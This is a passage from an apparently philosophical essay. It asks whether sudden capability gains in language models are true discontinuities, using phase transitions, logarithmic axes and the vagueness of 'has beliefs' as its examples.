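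### Why a steep rise is not a true discontinuity

Researchers often compare a sudden gain in ability to a phase transition, such as water boiling. In the mathematics of phase transitions, a property like density can change by a finite amount at an exact temperature. McKenzie points out that such true discontinuities exist only in infinite systems, which is also a problem for claims about language models.

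A simple formula shows what happens in a finite system. Suppose that the chance of finding a system of *N* particles in its ordered state is

1 / (1 + e^(−*Nx*)),

where *x* is the distance past the transition point in suitable units. The chance always rises smoothly, but it rises over a narrower range as *N* grows:

| Number of particles | Range of *x* over which the chance rises from 10% to 90% |
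|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.0044 |
| 10²³ | 4.4 × 10⁻²³ |

Only an infinite system would jump with no states in between. A language model has finitely many parameters, so even the steepest possible rise in one is a very fast climb, with possible states partway up that could be borderline cases of belief.

This helps the tolerance premise less than it may seem to. A kettle holds finitely many molecules, but we can still tell when the water has boiled away. Similarly, if a model gained every belief-relevant capacity in a single training step, the models before and after that step would differ so much that it would be reasonable to call only the second a believer. Whether the premise holds depends on how much changes between neighbours, whether or not the change is a discontinuity in the mathematical sense.

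Boiling also shows that the same change can be sudden or smooth, depending on how we make it. At ordinary pressure, water's density falls suddenly when it turns to steam. But we can turn liquid water into steam without a jump if we raise the pressure far enough, then raise the temperature, and then lower the pressure again. On this route, the water passes through states that are neither clearly liquid nor clearly gas, so "liquid" is vague, even though its cut-off seems sharp at ordinary pressure.

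Developers can also make a model stronger in different ways, such as training it longer, adding parameters or changing the data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* gives an example from the partly erased Qwen models. When exam questions made up 5% of the training text, most copies of the 0.5B model couldn't answer in the right format, but above 20% they all could. The 1.5B model needed far fewer exam questions. A capacity might jump when a model is strengthened in one way and rise gradually when it is strengthened in another.

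For a similar reason, Krakauer and colleagues doubt the comparison with physics. A physicist who heats water changes one quantity, its temperature, but "scale" covers billions of interdependent parameters and a huge amount of text. Two models at neighbouring points on a graph can therefore differ in many ways that the graph doesn't show.

A smooth change can still produce something new. McKenzie gives the example of molten glass, which hardens gradually as it cools. There is no exact temperature at which it becomes solid, but a cold window is clearly different from a hot liquid. If belief developed in the same way, the lack of a jump would be no reason to doubt that the largest models have it.

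### How the choice of axis changes the curve

Whether a curve looks smooth or sudden depends partly on how someone draws it. Imagine a model family that gains one percentage point for every 100 million parameters. On an ordinary axis, its scores form a straight line. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step multiplies the number of parameters by ten, the same scores look like a breakthrough:

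| Parameters | Score |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 1% |
| 1 billion | 10% |
| 10 billion | 100% |

McKenzie reproduces a graph from Wei and colleagues in which performance on modular arithmetic begins to rise sharply at about 10²² training operations. The axis is logarithmic and runs from about 10¹⁸ to 10²⁴, so the flat stretch takes up two-thirds of it. On a linear axis covering the same range, the flat stretch would take up only the first 1%, and the ability would seem to be there almost from the start.

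The choice of score has a similar effect, even among continuous scores free of metric artefacts. An improvement from 50% to 90% is much larger in percentage points than one from 99% to 99.9%, but the odds of a right answer rise by about the same factor in both cases, from 1:1 to 9:1 and from 99:1 to 999:1. Someone who cares how often a model makes mistakes might prefer the odds, because both improvements greatly reduce errors.

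Whether the rise is smooth or sudden is therefore partly a matter of convention. Stretching an axis can make a climb look steep or gentle, but it can't create or remove a true gap or change how much two particular models differ. In a training run, the natural smallest step is a single update, but size has no such obvious unit, since a series could grow by one parameter at a time or by 1%.

We could avoid choosing an axis by ordering models directly by the capacities that belief requires. If belief required only steady answers, we could order models by how steady their answers are and ignore their number of parameters. A "jump with size" would then be a range of steadiness in which there happened to be no models, just as the village had no men with thinning hair.

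### Four combinations

A smooth rise and a sudden jump are each compatible with both a vague and a sharp meaning. Which one follows depends on the extra premise:

| | "Has beliefs" is vague | "Has beliefs" is sharp |
|---|---|---|
| **Capacities rise smoothly** | **Example:** "tall". **Extra premise:** nothing in the use or nature of belief selects a cut-off. | **Example:** "over two metres tall". **Extra premise:** use or nature selects one exact value, whether or not anyone can find it. |
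| **Capacities jump** | **Example:** "liquid". **Extra premise:** borderline models are possible even if the series skips them, or the required capacities jump at different places and nothing settles which of them counts. | **Example:** "has 79 protons", since no atom can have 78 and a half. **Extra premise:** the jump is in what belief requires, the word follows that division, and no possible model is a borderline case. |
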